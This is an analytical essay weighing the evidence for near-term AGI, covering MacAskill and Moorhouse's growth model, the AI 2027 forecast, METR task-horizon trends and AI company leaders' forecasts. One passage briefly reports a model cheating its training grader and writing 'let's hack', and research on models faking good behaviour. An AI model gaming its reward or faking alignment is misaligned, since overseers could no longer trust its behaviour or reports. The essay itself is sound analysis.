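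If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technological growth in the equation settles at 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Fitting a century of progress into a decade means sustaining ten times that rate for ten years. Reaching that rate at once would take about 21.5 times as many researchers, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Keeping it up would then require their number to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, research effort would have to double roughly every year, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level by the end of the decade.

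MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with two scenarios for the ten years after parity. The figures in brackets are totals for the decade.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | No growth | 2 times a year (1,000) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year (10,000) | 5 times a year (10 million) |
| Computing for running AI | 2 times a year (1,000) | 2.5 times a year (10,000) |
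| AI research effort | 5 times a year (10 million) | 25 times a year (100 trillion) |

In the conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after training runs have hit the limits of the electricity supply, and there is no software feedback loop. Research effort still grows ten-million-fold, which the equation turns into more than 300 years of progress in a decade. (At one point the authors give the low end as ten billion, but the factors in their own table multiply to ten million.)

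The conclusion does not depend on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would accelerate AI progress, but they expect a century's worth of progress in a decade either way.

### Would experiments and equipment hold it back?

The main objection is that the equation models research as pure thought, when research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and people to run them. Some experiments must happen one after another, and a drug trial cannot finish before the patients have had time to get better or worse. If the number of AI scientists grew a thousandfold and the number of laboratories stayed the same, most of the new scientists would be waiting for equipment.

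MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this would slow things down, but they doubt that it would slow them enough. They point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine stalled. This is true, but it supports their wider argument less than they need. The dangers that worry them include physical things such as new weapons, drones and industry in space, which a century of progress in mathematics would not necessarily produce.

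Their second reply is better. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the right ones and analysing the results. The scarcity would also create a huge incentive to build more laboratories, first with human workers and later with robots. They add that AIs doing research would have advantages no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once and the ability to spend thousands of lifetimes on a single problem.

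To allow for the remaining friction, they assume that a century of progress in a decade would need ten times as much AI research effort as the equation implies. That raises the requirement from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times. The conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

This margin depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this version, each doubling of research effort adds a fixed amount to the speed of progress instead of multiplying it, because the most useful parallel work gets done first and the rest has to wait for experiments. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that with this included, "the case no longer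 seems clear".

The argument is strong if extra researchers keep speeding up science at roughly the historical rate, and doubtful otherwise. Historical data cannot settle whether they would, because no one has observed a field whose research staff grew ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not", which seems about as strong a claim as the evidence can support, and perhaps slightly too strong.

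*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a similar problem in AI research by estimating how easily companies can replace chips with more research labour. The same data support opposite conclusions depending on which of its two models is right. In the baseline model, a company with ten times the researchers and the same chips could get much more done. In the alternative model, where experiments must grow with the largest training runs, adding researchers is pointless without more chips.

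*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that companies could run short of chips for training new models or running the AI researchers. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

Forethought's work on this subject has also drawn criticism. One commenter on its funding page noted that its estimate of *r* (the returns to research effort) for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, a range compatible with either fading or accelerating progress. These doubts count against the aggressive scenario but not the conservative one, which assumes that no such loop occurs.

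### The grand challenges

If a century of technology arrived in a decade, people would also have to make a century's worth of difficult decisions in that decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling would strongly affect how good the future is. Besides the questions about space, digital minds and automated armies, their list includes AI systems escaping human control, a small group using AI to seize power, new weapons, damage to public reasoning, and technologies that could fix one group's values in place for centuries.

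In one example, they calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. An economy a thousand times larger could also build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads, which would make a nuclear winter much more likely. Even clean energy has a limit, because fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees through waste heat alone.

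Other challenges involve opportunities that people might waste. AI could check facts, forecast events and help rivals find agreements they would never have found alone. It could also make almost everyone rich. But citizens who know that machines can argue persuasively for any position may stop listening to arguments, including good ones. And a government could restrict the new technologies so much that people never gain that wealth.

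A remedy for one challenge can make another worse. Some people want to merge all AGI development into a single project so that competing companies have less reason to cut corners on safety, but whoever ran that project would have enormous power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to rebel, but might also prevent researchers from using some methods of making AI safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is a mistake to treat AI as a single-issue problem, even if that issue is as serious as losing control of AI.

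### Why not leave it to later AI?

A reader could accept all of this and still see no reason to work on anything except AI safety. On this view, a hostile superintelligent AI would take over and make the law of asteroid mining irrelevant, while a friendly one could write better space law than human lawyers in far less time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Molecular manufacturing will probably come late, for example, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. But they give several reasons why work on other problems can't be put off.

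Some challenges will come before AI is good enough to solve them. An AI system that can help stage a coup may exist years before one that could design a better constitution. If the coup succeeds, its leaders will control the later system and are unlikely to use it to give up power.

Some decisions are also happening already. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If the next lasts half as long, it could still be in force when companies can mine asteroids with robots. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so those in charge during an intelligence explosion may take office before it starts.

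Their most interesting reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have nothing to gain from signing. Suppose a government thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting to superintelligence first and controlling everything. It would probably prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources, since superintelligence would make the world so rich that even a fifth would be more than it could easily spend. Its rival might also accept a guaranteed share.

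The bargain's weakness is that the winner would have nothing to gain from keeping it either. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard and suggest that AI could help, which leaves part of the problem for future AI to solve. The case for early work on space law or on the choice of leaders is stronger, because that work doesn't require anyone to bind a future superpower.

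People can also prepare to use AI's help when it comes. In early 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Excellent AI advice would do little good if procurement rules kept governments from using it for two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing those rules, training staff and agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

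### What depends on the date

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what would follow if AI could replace human researchers. Most of its argument would be equally strong or weak if that happened in 2050 instead of 2030. Its conservative scenario even assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers late, when training runs can no longer grow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper exists in two versions with different timelines. In the PDF, they call it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers within "the coming years". On Forethought's website, the same sentence has "the coming decade or two". The difference is large for anyone planning a career, but the growth equation, the list of challenges and the reasons for not waiting are the same in both versions.

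How urgent the work is depends on when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, and that it could easily start in the next ten years. They also argue that much of the preparation wastes little if it proves unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts.

That seems right for a few researchers working on space law or the rights of digital minds. It is less true of 80,000 Hours, which stopped producing new advice on most other subjects because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. Bowerman called the decision a bet that might fail. If AGI takes until 2060, the organisation will have given up much useful work on other problems to start early on AGI.

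## What evidence do the main texts give for expecting AGI soon?

Two of the most prominent texts of the revival rely very little on company heads' forecasts to support their short timelines. *AI 2027* mentions these forecasts in its opening lines, then argues mainly from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. MacAskill and Moorhouse never cite a company head on when AGI will arrive. Both texts do use results that developers published about themselves. They also depend on a judgement about how much better AI must get before it can do a researcher's job, which no source can supply.

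This section looks closely at two prominent texts, which can't represent the whole field. The first had a great many readers, and the second contains the revival's fullest argument.

We can test whether a conclusion depends on a citation by deleting the citation and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a surveyor's report might open with a neighbour's opinion that the roof will fall in, then give measurements of the rot in the beams. The opinion draws the reader's attention, but the case for a new roof depends only on the measurements. The main texts conclude that AGI has a large enough chance of arriving within about ten years to justify preparing now. We can test this conclusion by deleting leader forecasts first, then developer-reported results.

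### The forecasts in the opening lines

*AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have more impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It says its scenario was informed by trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. It then reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years, quotes Altman on OpenAI's aim of building superintelligence, and asks what that might look like.

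The sentence about the three company heads was slightly out of date when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, because Hassabis had gone back to an estimate of five to ten years the month before. Nothing later in the argument depends on his estimate. The whole paragraph encourages readers to continue but doesn't support the predicted date. Altman's remark is a little more useful as evidence, because the story assumes a company that is trying hard to automate its own research, and a chief executive is a fairly good source on what his own company is trying to do.

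Of the five items on the team's list, trend extrapolation bears most directly on the date. The team also ran about 25 wargames, in which people around a table act out how events might unfold. Wargames are a sensible way to find out how a government might react to the theft of a powerful model, but they can't show how fast AI will improve, since the players know no more about that than anyone else. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work.

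The forecasting successes belong mostly to one co-author, who wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, heavy use of computing power when models answer questions, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These predictions are impressive, but the team admits that he also got many things wrong, and readers would need to see those errors to judge his record.

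Daniel Kokotajlo's experience as a researcher at OpenAI falls outside the four kinds of evidence. He knows things about how such a company operates that outsiders don't. He is more independent than Altman because he no longer works there, but readers can't check what he saw, and his knowledge gets older every month.

### From 15 minutes to several years

*AI 2027* gives its argument for 2027 in a box partway through the story. It cites METR's finding that the length of coding task AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. It says that if the trend continues to speed up, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years.

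This claim depends on the words "continues to speed up". In February 2025 the best model in METR's study had an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. The table projects that horizon under several scenarios. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one. The 89-day figure is METR's 2026 estimate for the period since 2024. The last row uses the kind of shrinking doubling time that critics of the forecast attacked.

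| Doubling time | 80% horizon in March 2027 | Date when it reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | About 3 hours | September 2032 |
| Four months throughout | About 19 hours | June 2029 |
| 89 days throughout | About 93 hours | April 2028 |
| Four months at first, then 10% shorter each time | About 160 hours | August 2027 |

If AI kept improving at any steady rate METR has measured, by March 2027 it could complete tasks that take people a little over two working weeks at most. Reaching a task length of one working year by then would require 13 doublings in 25 months, or about one every eight weeks. The forecast concerns the leading company's internal systems, which may be some months ahead of anything on sale, and that would close part of the gap. In December 2025 the team replaced the graph that accompanied this argument because they had generated the original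 curve incorrectly.

METR's data therefore support a fast trend, but the acceleration comes from the authors' judgement. They are open about how much of the story is judgement. They say that for the period up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. During 2027 their fictional AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so a change that takes a year in the story might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

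The forecast in *AI 2027* also depends on some inventions arriving on time. One is "neuralese", in which a model passes long strings of numbers back to itself instead of writing its thoughts in words. A single word fragment carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese might transmit over 1,000 times more. *AI 2027* knew of no leading company using it in its best models. It guessed that this was because neuralese makes training less efficient, and forecast that the method would be worthwhile by April 2027. If it isn't, *AI 2027* suggests that something else might do the same job. No company leader's statement or published test result supports the April 2027 date, so removing such sources can't weaken the case for it.

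The case for urgency is much stronger than the case for AGI in 2027. Even in the slowest row of the table, AI reaches tasks in 2032 that would take a person a working year. That is well within a decade, and the projection uses neither leaders' forecasts nor developers' self-reported scores. It doesn't show whether AI that succeeds on METR's tidy programming tasks could do a researcher's whole job.

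Developers' own results matter more to the part of the story in which the AI turns against its makers. *AI 2027* cites OpenAI's report that a model had cheated the system that graded it during training and had written "let's hack" in its chain of thought. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to do what it thought would earn reward, and joint work by Anthropic and Redwood Research on models that fake good behaviour. Without these results, the scenario would have less evidence for deception, but its dates would stay the same. A company also has less reason to exaggerate results like these than a mathematics score, because they make its product look worse.

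### A paper without leader forecasts

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by claiming that there is now "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. The footnote to that sentence cites only Metaculus.

The Metaculus forecast supports the claim but doesn't quite match it. The forecast is about a system that passes a set of tests at roughly human level, whereas the claim is about AI far beyond that level. To get from one to the other within a decade, AI would have to keep improving quickly after catching up with people, and much of the paper argues that it would.

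The company heads might also have influenced the paper indirectly, through Metaculus. The paper uses the forecast of 5 February 2025, just after the median dropped in January. Even if the company heads' statements caused the entire drop, which is rather implausible, removing their influence would put the median back at July 2031, only six years after the paper. By January 2026 the median had moved to November 2033, still within a decade of the paper. Errors of this size don't undermine a claim as modest as "a serious chance".

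MacAskill and Moorhouse name AI company leaders in two passages, neither of which concerns timing. A footnote about the risk of losing control of AI lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. The footnote doesn't rely on them alone, since it also lists three eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, and cites a survey in which just over half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more. Amodei appears once more in the conclusion, which borrows his phrase about a country of geniuses.

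The paper says AI will probably match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades, and could come close in well under one. The second, weaker claim makes the work more urgent, and it depends on an argument from trends.

### How developers' figures enter the argument

The trend argument starts with the difference between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a gain of 5 to 50 times from better algorithms, and conclude that GPT-4 had somewhere between 100,000 and a million times as much "effective" computation, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. This increase was enough to turn a program that wrote barely coherent text into a useful assistant.

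They expect at least one more millionfold increase before training runs meet limits such as electricity supply. They calculate that this would take just over four years at the current rate of 30-fold a year. That rate includes Anthropic's threefold estimate for improvements after training, which they took from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules.

Without Anthropic's estimate, the rate falls to about tenfold a year, and the millionfold increase takes six years. If it began in March 2025, it would end in early 2031 instead of spring 2029.

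Even that overstates the importance of Anthropic's estimate, because the original calculation is inconsistent. It includes improvements made after training in the annual rate of progress but not in the size of the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With those improvements included, the leap is closer to ten-millionfold, according to another passage in the paper. At 30-fold a year, a leap of that size takes about 4.7 years. So when both the rate and the leap include these improvements, removing Anthropic's estimate delays the leap by a little over a year.

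The outside estimate of growth in training computation is a much larger source of doubt. Without Anthropic's figure, a millionfold leap takes about nine years at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval (1.5-fold growth a year) and a little under four at the top (11.8-fold). The interval is wide partly because companies no longer say how much computation they use, so missing information from developers adds more uncertainty here than their possible exaggeration does.

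MacAskill and Moorhouse rely more directly on OpenAI for their evidence about programming. They cite an OpenAI paper for their claim that the best AI systems can already beat all but the very best programmers in competitions. On Codeforces, a popular programming contest website, only about 200 active users had a higher rating than the best AI. They also write that AI can solve more than 70% of real problems in open-source software. Their source is the 71.7% score that OpenAI announced for o3 in its December livestream.

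Nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed the second figure in March 2025, because o3 had not yet been released. A footnote cites the livestream, but in the main text the company's announcement reads like an established fact about what AI could "already" do.

Without the two OpenAI results, the paper still has METR's two studies, which matter more to its argument than OpenAI's results because they measure work close to AI research. The paper extends METR's time-horizon trend and finds that within three to six years AI could automate many tasks that take experts up to a month. It also cites Epoch AI's tests on doctoral-level science questions, though it notes that experts agree on the right answer to only about three quarters of the questions in that set.

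Some information from developers is hard to fake. To show that AI is getting cheaper to run, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an archived OpenAI price list from 2022 with what Nebius, a cloud company, charged in 2025 to run a small Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model scored 73.0 on a broad test of knowledge, against 64.8 for the older OpenAI model. The Llama score comes from Meta's own paper, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test. A price is an offer that the seller has to honour, so it deserves more trust than a score in a livestream. A strict rule against developers' figures would also exclude this good evidence.

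The table sorts the main pieces of evidence in both texts.

| Text | Claim | Source given | Kind of evidence | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AGI within five years | The three company heads | Leader forecast | None on the argument |
| *AI 2027* | A superhuman coder, most likely in 2027 | METR's trend, plus the team's own estimates | Outside measurement and independent forecast | The forecast loses its main basis |
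| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade | Metaculus | Independent forecast | The claim must rest on trends alone |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Training computation grows 4.5-fold a year | Epoch AI | Outside estimate, partly from company disclosures | The trend argument fails |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Improvements after training add threefold a year | Anthropic | Developer-reported result | A delay of one to two years |
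| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI rivals the best competitive programmers | OpenAI's paper | Developer-reported result | Small |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI solves over 70% of real software problems | OpenAI's livestream | Developer-reported result | Small |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Task length doubles about every seven months | METR | Outside measurement | The main evidence on longer tasks disappears |

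### The step that no source supplies

Even if effective computation grows another millionfold on schedule, the resulting AI may not be able to replace a researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that progress on this scale seems "fairly likely to us" to produce models better than the best human researchers. Their analogy to the last such leap is reasonable, since that leap brought abilities few people would have guessed from GPT-2. But effective computation is an input, and nobody knows how much of it an AI needs to do research.

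They acknowledge what METR's research problems leave out, such as choosing which direction to pursue, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for an experiment to finish. They also concede that turning AI systems that score well on tests into useful researchers will take much more work, but answer that companies have huge incentives to do it. Companies will very likely try, but they have also had huge incentives to build fully self-driving cars, and those took much longer than their makers promised.

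The paper's second estimate, of how much algorithms could improve, has a similar gap. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training a future GPT-6 to take about 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many, and infer that AI could become 100,000 times more efficient before it equals the brain. They acknowledge that this comparison works only if GPT-6 is as capable as a person. The estimate helps show how far a software feedback loop could improve AI once it reaches human level, but it can't be evidence that AI will reach that level, because it assumes that it does.

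### A case that starts from spending

The case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously can also start from money and electricity, without relying on company leaders' predictions. In early 2025, growth in training computation and better algorithms were together increasing effective computation about twelvefold a year. At that rate, by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times as much effective computation as GPT-4, roughly repeating the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

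With newer methods, developers could also train models to reason, let them reason for longer, and turn them into agents by adding memory and tools. An agent makes a plan, acts on it, checks the result and revises the plan, so it can attempt a whole project instead of answering one question at a time.

Such growth is hard to sustain for long. Training a model of the size expected in 2028 might cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of annual profits of $50 billion to $100 billion. Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and later increases would require trillions. Electricity also limits growth. If AI chips kept selling at the rate of early 2025, they would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use at least 40%.

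If AI improves mainly because these inputs grow, AGI is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest. Either it arrives by about 2030 or progress probably slows considerably. On this view, the next few years matter a lot even to someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely, because a large share of the total chance of AGI falls in those years. Preparation that starts in 2031 may miss the most dangerous period.

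This argument doesn't depend on company leaders' forecasts. It uses only one developer claim, Amodei's projection of the $10 billion cost, and a large error in that figure wouldn't change the conclusion much. Because training computation is growing fourfold a year, even a fourfold error would move the financial limit by only about a year.

Doubts about what AI learns are a stronger objection to the argument. AI might become superhuman at problems whose answers a computer can check but remain poor at long, vague projects with no clear test of success. Programmers, for instance, spend much of their time working out what to build and talking to colleagues. If writing code is half of the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so productivity less than doubles.

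AI would then remain a very good tool. It might not earn enough to pay for training runs above $10 billion, and progress could slow sharply after about 2028 without having produced AGI.

One reply is that the length of task AI can complete has kept rising. Another is that a long project usually consists of shorter tasks, such as making a plan and carrying out its first step. The first reply relies on METR's data, which show that AI can handle longer tasks with clear goals but are rather weak evidence about tasks with vague goals. The argument from spending therefore has the same weakness as the other two, and adding or removing quotations from company heads would not fix it.

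### How much each question depends on a date

Some other texts of the revival rely less on evidence about timing. The five security problems in RAND's paper would be more pressing if AGI arrived early, but amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction would be just as dangerous in 2045. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about a gradual loss of influence doesn't depend on a particular date either.

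Aschenbrenner's essays depend much more on the forecast that AGI will arrive soon. A reader who expects companies to automate AI research only in 2050 has little reason to worry about how well OpenAI protects its secrets today, since anything stolen now would be worthless by then.

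## How much weight do company leaders' forecasts deserve?

When the head of an AI company says that AGI is a few years away, that is only weak evidence that it is, because he would probably say much the same if AGI were further off. Dated forecasts of specific results are more useful, and the deadlines for several have now passed. The easiest to check is Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, which had still not clearly come true after more than twice the time he allowed. But academic researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress in surveys, so it would also have been a mistake to ignore the leaders.

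### Reasons to discount the forecasts

AI companies spend enormous sums years before they can earn them back, so their leaders must persuade investors to wait. In the AFP news report *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, Barfield (2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that the companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps persuade investors, since few would pay much today for profits that start in 2050.

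The sums have grown since then. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and planned to raise more than $100 billion for data centres, recruitment and training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026). The following month it offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. In a video for prospective investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to the Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The seven founders own nearly 500 million shares, which would be worth $35 billion to $39 billion at the expected share price, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic files for potential record-breaking stock market debut*.

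Bold forecasts also help with hiring. A researcher choosing between two jobs may prefer the company that claims to be three years from the most important invention in history, especially if it pays her partly in shares. Over time, most of the staff may be people who believe the forecast, so their boss would hear fewer doubts about it.

Leaders may also be sincere and still too optimistic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told AFP that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that bet on them. Amodei seems to be an example. In 2007, long before he ran a company or had shares to sell, he told a friend that AI would surpass the human brain by 2040, according to New York Times reporting repeated in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. This is evidence that he is sincere. But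 if mostly people with such views end up running AI companies, agreement among three company heads is weak evidence that they are right.

Vague definitions make it hard to prove anyone wrong. Altman could claim success with a system that Hassabis would not call AGI at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and organisations changing how they work, which is much slower. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings. So a leader who knows exactly what next year's model can do may still have no special insight into when it will transform the economy, because that depends on hospitals, insurers and courts. This is a good objection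 to forecasts about jobs and growth, but a weaker one to forecasts about AI research, because an AI company can start using its own models immediately.

### What leaders know that outsiders don't

Company heads see models and training results months before the public does. 80,000 Hours cites this as a reason not to dismiss their forecasts. It judges that they have been too optimistic but still among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, but perhaps only by a few years. Published AI researchers were too cautious in their forecasts, even about simple programming.

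Company leaders may be right about AGI even though they have an interest in what they predict, so it makes sense to consult their forecasts and allow for their enthusiasm. Hassabis provides a rough check on how much to allow, because Google can fund his work from its profits and he has less need to impress outside investors. He has generally given the longest estimates of the three, as we would expect if fundraising shortens forecasts. But at Davos in January 2026 he kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. That is still a short timeline, so fundraising can't be the only reason for short forecasts. The comparison is loose because he also has the strictest definition of AGI, which would lengthen his estimate whatever his motives.

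The sceptics' best reply is that inside knowledge doesn't extend far into the future. Customers could use a version of o3 four months after OpenAI announced it. A leader who has seen the next model may know today what everyone else will know in six months, but he learns little from it about 2029. If inside knowledge matters, it should help most with short-term forecasts about the leader's own company. Amodei's forecast about code was of this kind, and it was inaccurate.

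Leaders' purchases are also evidence of what they believe. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei had given two reasons why Anthropic was not ordering vastly more computing power for mid-2027. He said that the world couldn't produce it, and that the "country of geniuses" might arrive in mid-2028 instead, in which case "You go bankrupt." This was prudent, but it means he was not willing to risk the company on his forecast being right to within a year.

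The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at more than $500 billion over the coming years, while the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion for computing alone. Anthropic clearly expects demand for AI to keep growing, but it doesn't need AGI to fill its data centres, because customers might use them for a very good programming tool.

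### Do warnings of danger make a leader more credible?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all said that AI could cause human extinction. Kersting thinks a company might call its own product deadly in order to sell it, though the leaders' defenders argue that this is unlikely. He told AFP that the message is "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which makes the product sound powerful and everyone else dependent on the company.

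If predicting AGI were good salesmanship, other technology companies would presumably do it too, but Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Later that year Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. This is only partial evidence against Kersting, because both companies already made large profits and didn't need investors to believe in AGI.

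Altman's record suggests that warning about AI can hurt an AI company's business. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product and many investors, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. The change suited OpenAI's business, though he may simply have changed his mind.

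Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, supports the same conclusion. thezvi finds that it plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. The length of its risk section, 93 of 335 pages, is weak evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes that companies commonly disclose many risks. Investors also find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed.

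In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called for compulsory testing of the most capable models, modelled on aviation safety, with the power to block or reverse a release. Such a law could cost his company, Anthropic, a great deal of money. It could also hurt smaller rivals more, since Anthropic already employs people to run these tests. The law would probably harm Anthropic more than help it, but not by so much that the proposal proves Amodei is disinterested.

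On balance, the warnings and some statements by staff are modest evidence that the leaders are sincere. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the decade. But someone can be sincerely worried about AGI and still be wrong about when it will arrive.

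### How far should one statement move a reader?

The usefulness of a statement depends on how much more often people would make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. She thinks that if it will, the head of an AI company is 95% likely to say so. If it won't, she thinks he is still 80% likely to say so, because he is an optimist with money to raise. (These numbers are invented.)

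She can imagine 1,000 situations like this one. AGI arrives within five years in 200 of them, and the leader predicts it in 190 of those. It doesn't arrive in that time in the other 800, but he predicts it in 640 of them. He therefore makes the prediction 830 times and is right 190 times, or 23%. His prediction should raise her estimate from 20% to 23%.

The table gives the result for two other statements, with the same starting point of 20%.

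| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI arrives within five years | Chance of hearing it if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company head says AGI will come within five years | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| A company head says it will take longer | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| A researcher with nothing to gain says it will come within five years | 60% | 15% | 50% |

The company head changes her estimate much more when he says something inconvenient. This is a reason to give Hassabis's return to five or ten years in March 2025 more weight than his "three to five years" in January. The later range still includes five years, so it should lower the estimate by less than in the second row.

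The same prediction from three company heads is not much stronger evidence than it is from one. If each decided what to say independently, hearing it from all three would raise the reader's estimate to about 30%. But they have similar incentives and follow one another's announcements, so the second and third statements add less than they would if they were independent.

A reader who thinks leaders are more honest can lower the second number, the chance that a company head would predict AGI within five years when it wasn't coming. If that chance were 40%, his prediction would raise her estimate to 37%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often leaders predict things that don't happen, and the leaders' record provides some evidence on that.

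### "Two or three years", twice

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. In January 2025 he again said two or three years, this time for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Critics say the predicted date keeps moving back. Elon Musk similarly said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that self-driving cars were about a year away.

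The comparison is not quite fair to Amodei, because chatting like an educated person is far easier than outperforming nearly everyone at nearly everything. His first forecast, due between August 2025 and August 2026, arguably came true, but nobody can score it properly because he said "could" and didn't say who would judge the conversation. The second isn't due until 2027 or 2028.

### The forecast about code

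In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that within a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The first prediction has a number and a deadline but is unclear about whose code he meant, which matters a great deal.

Ryan Greenblatt assessed the forecast a little over seven months later in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He considered only code written at Anthropic, the interpretation most favourable to Amodei. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that staff merged into shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. If throwaway scripts count, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90%, but few people would understand the forecast that way. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers can't check his figure.

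Amodei described the result more generously. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Amodei's statements troubled Greenblatt more than the missed deadline did, because Anthropic wants governments to trust what it says about the dangers of its models.

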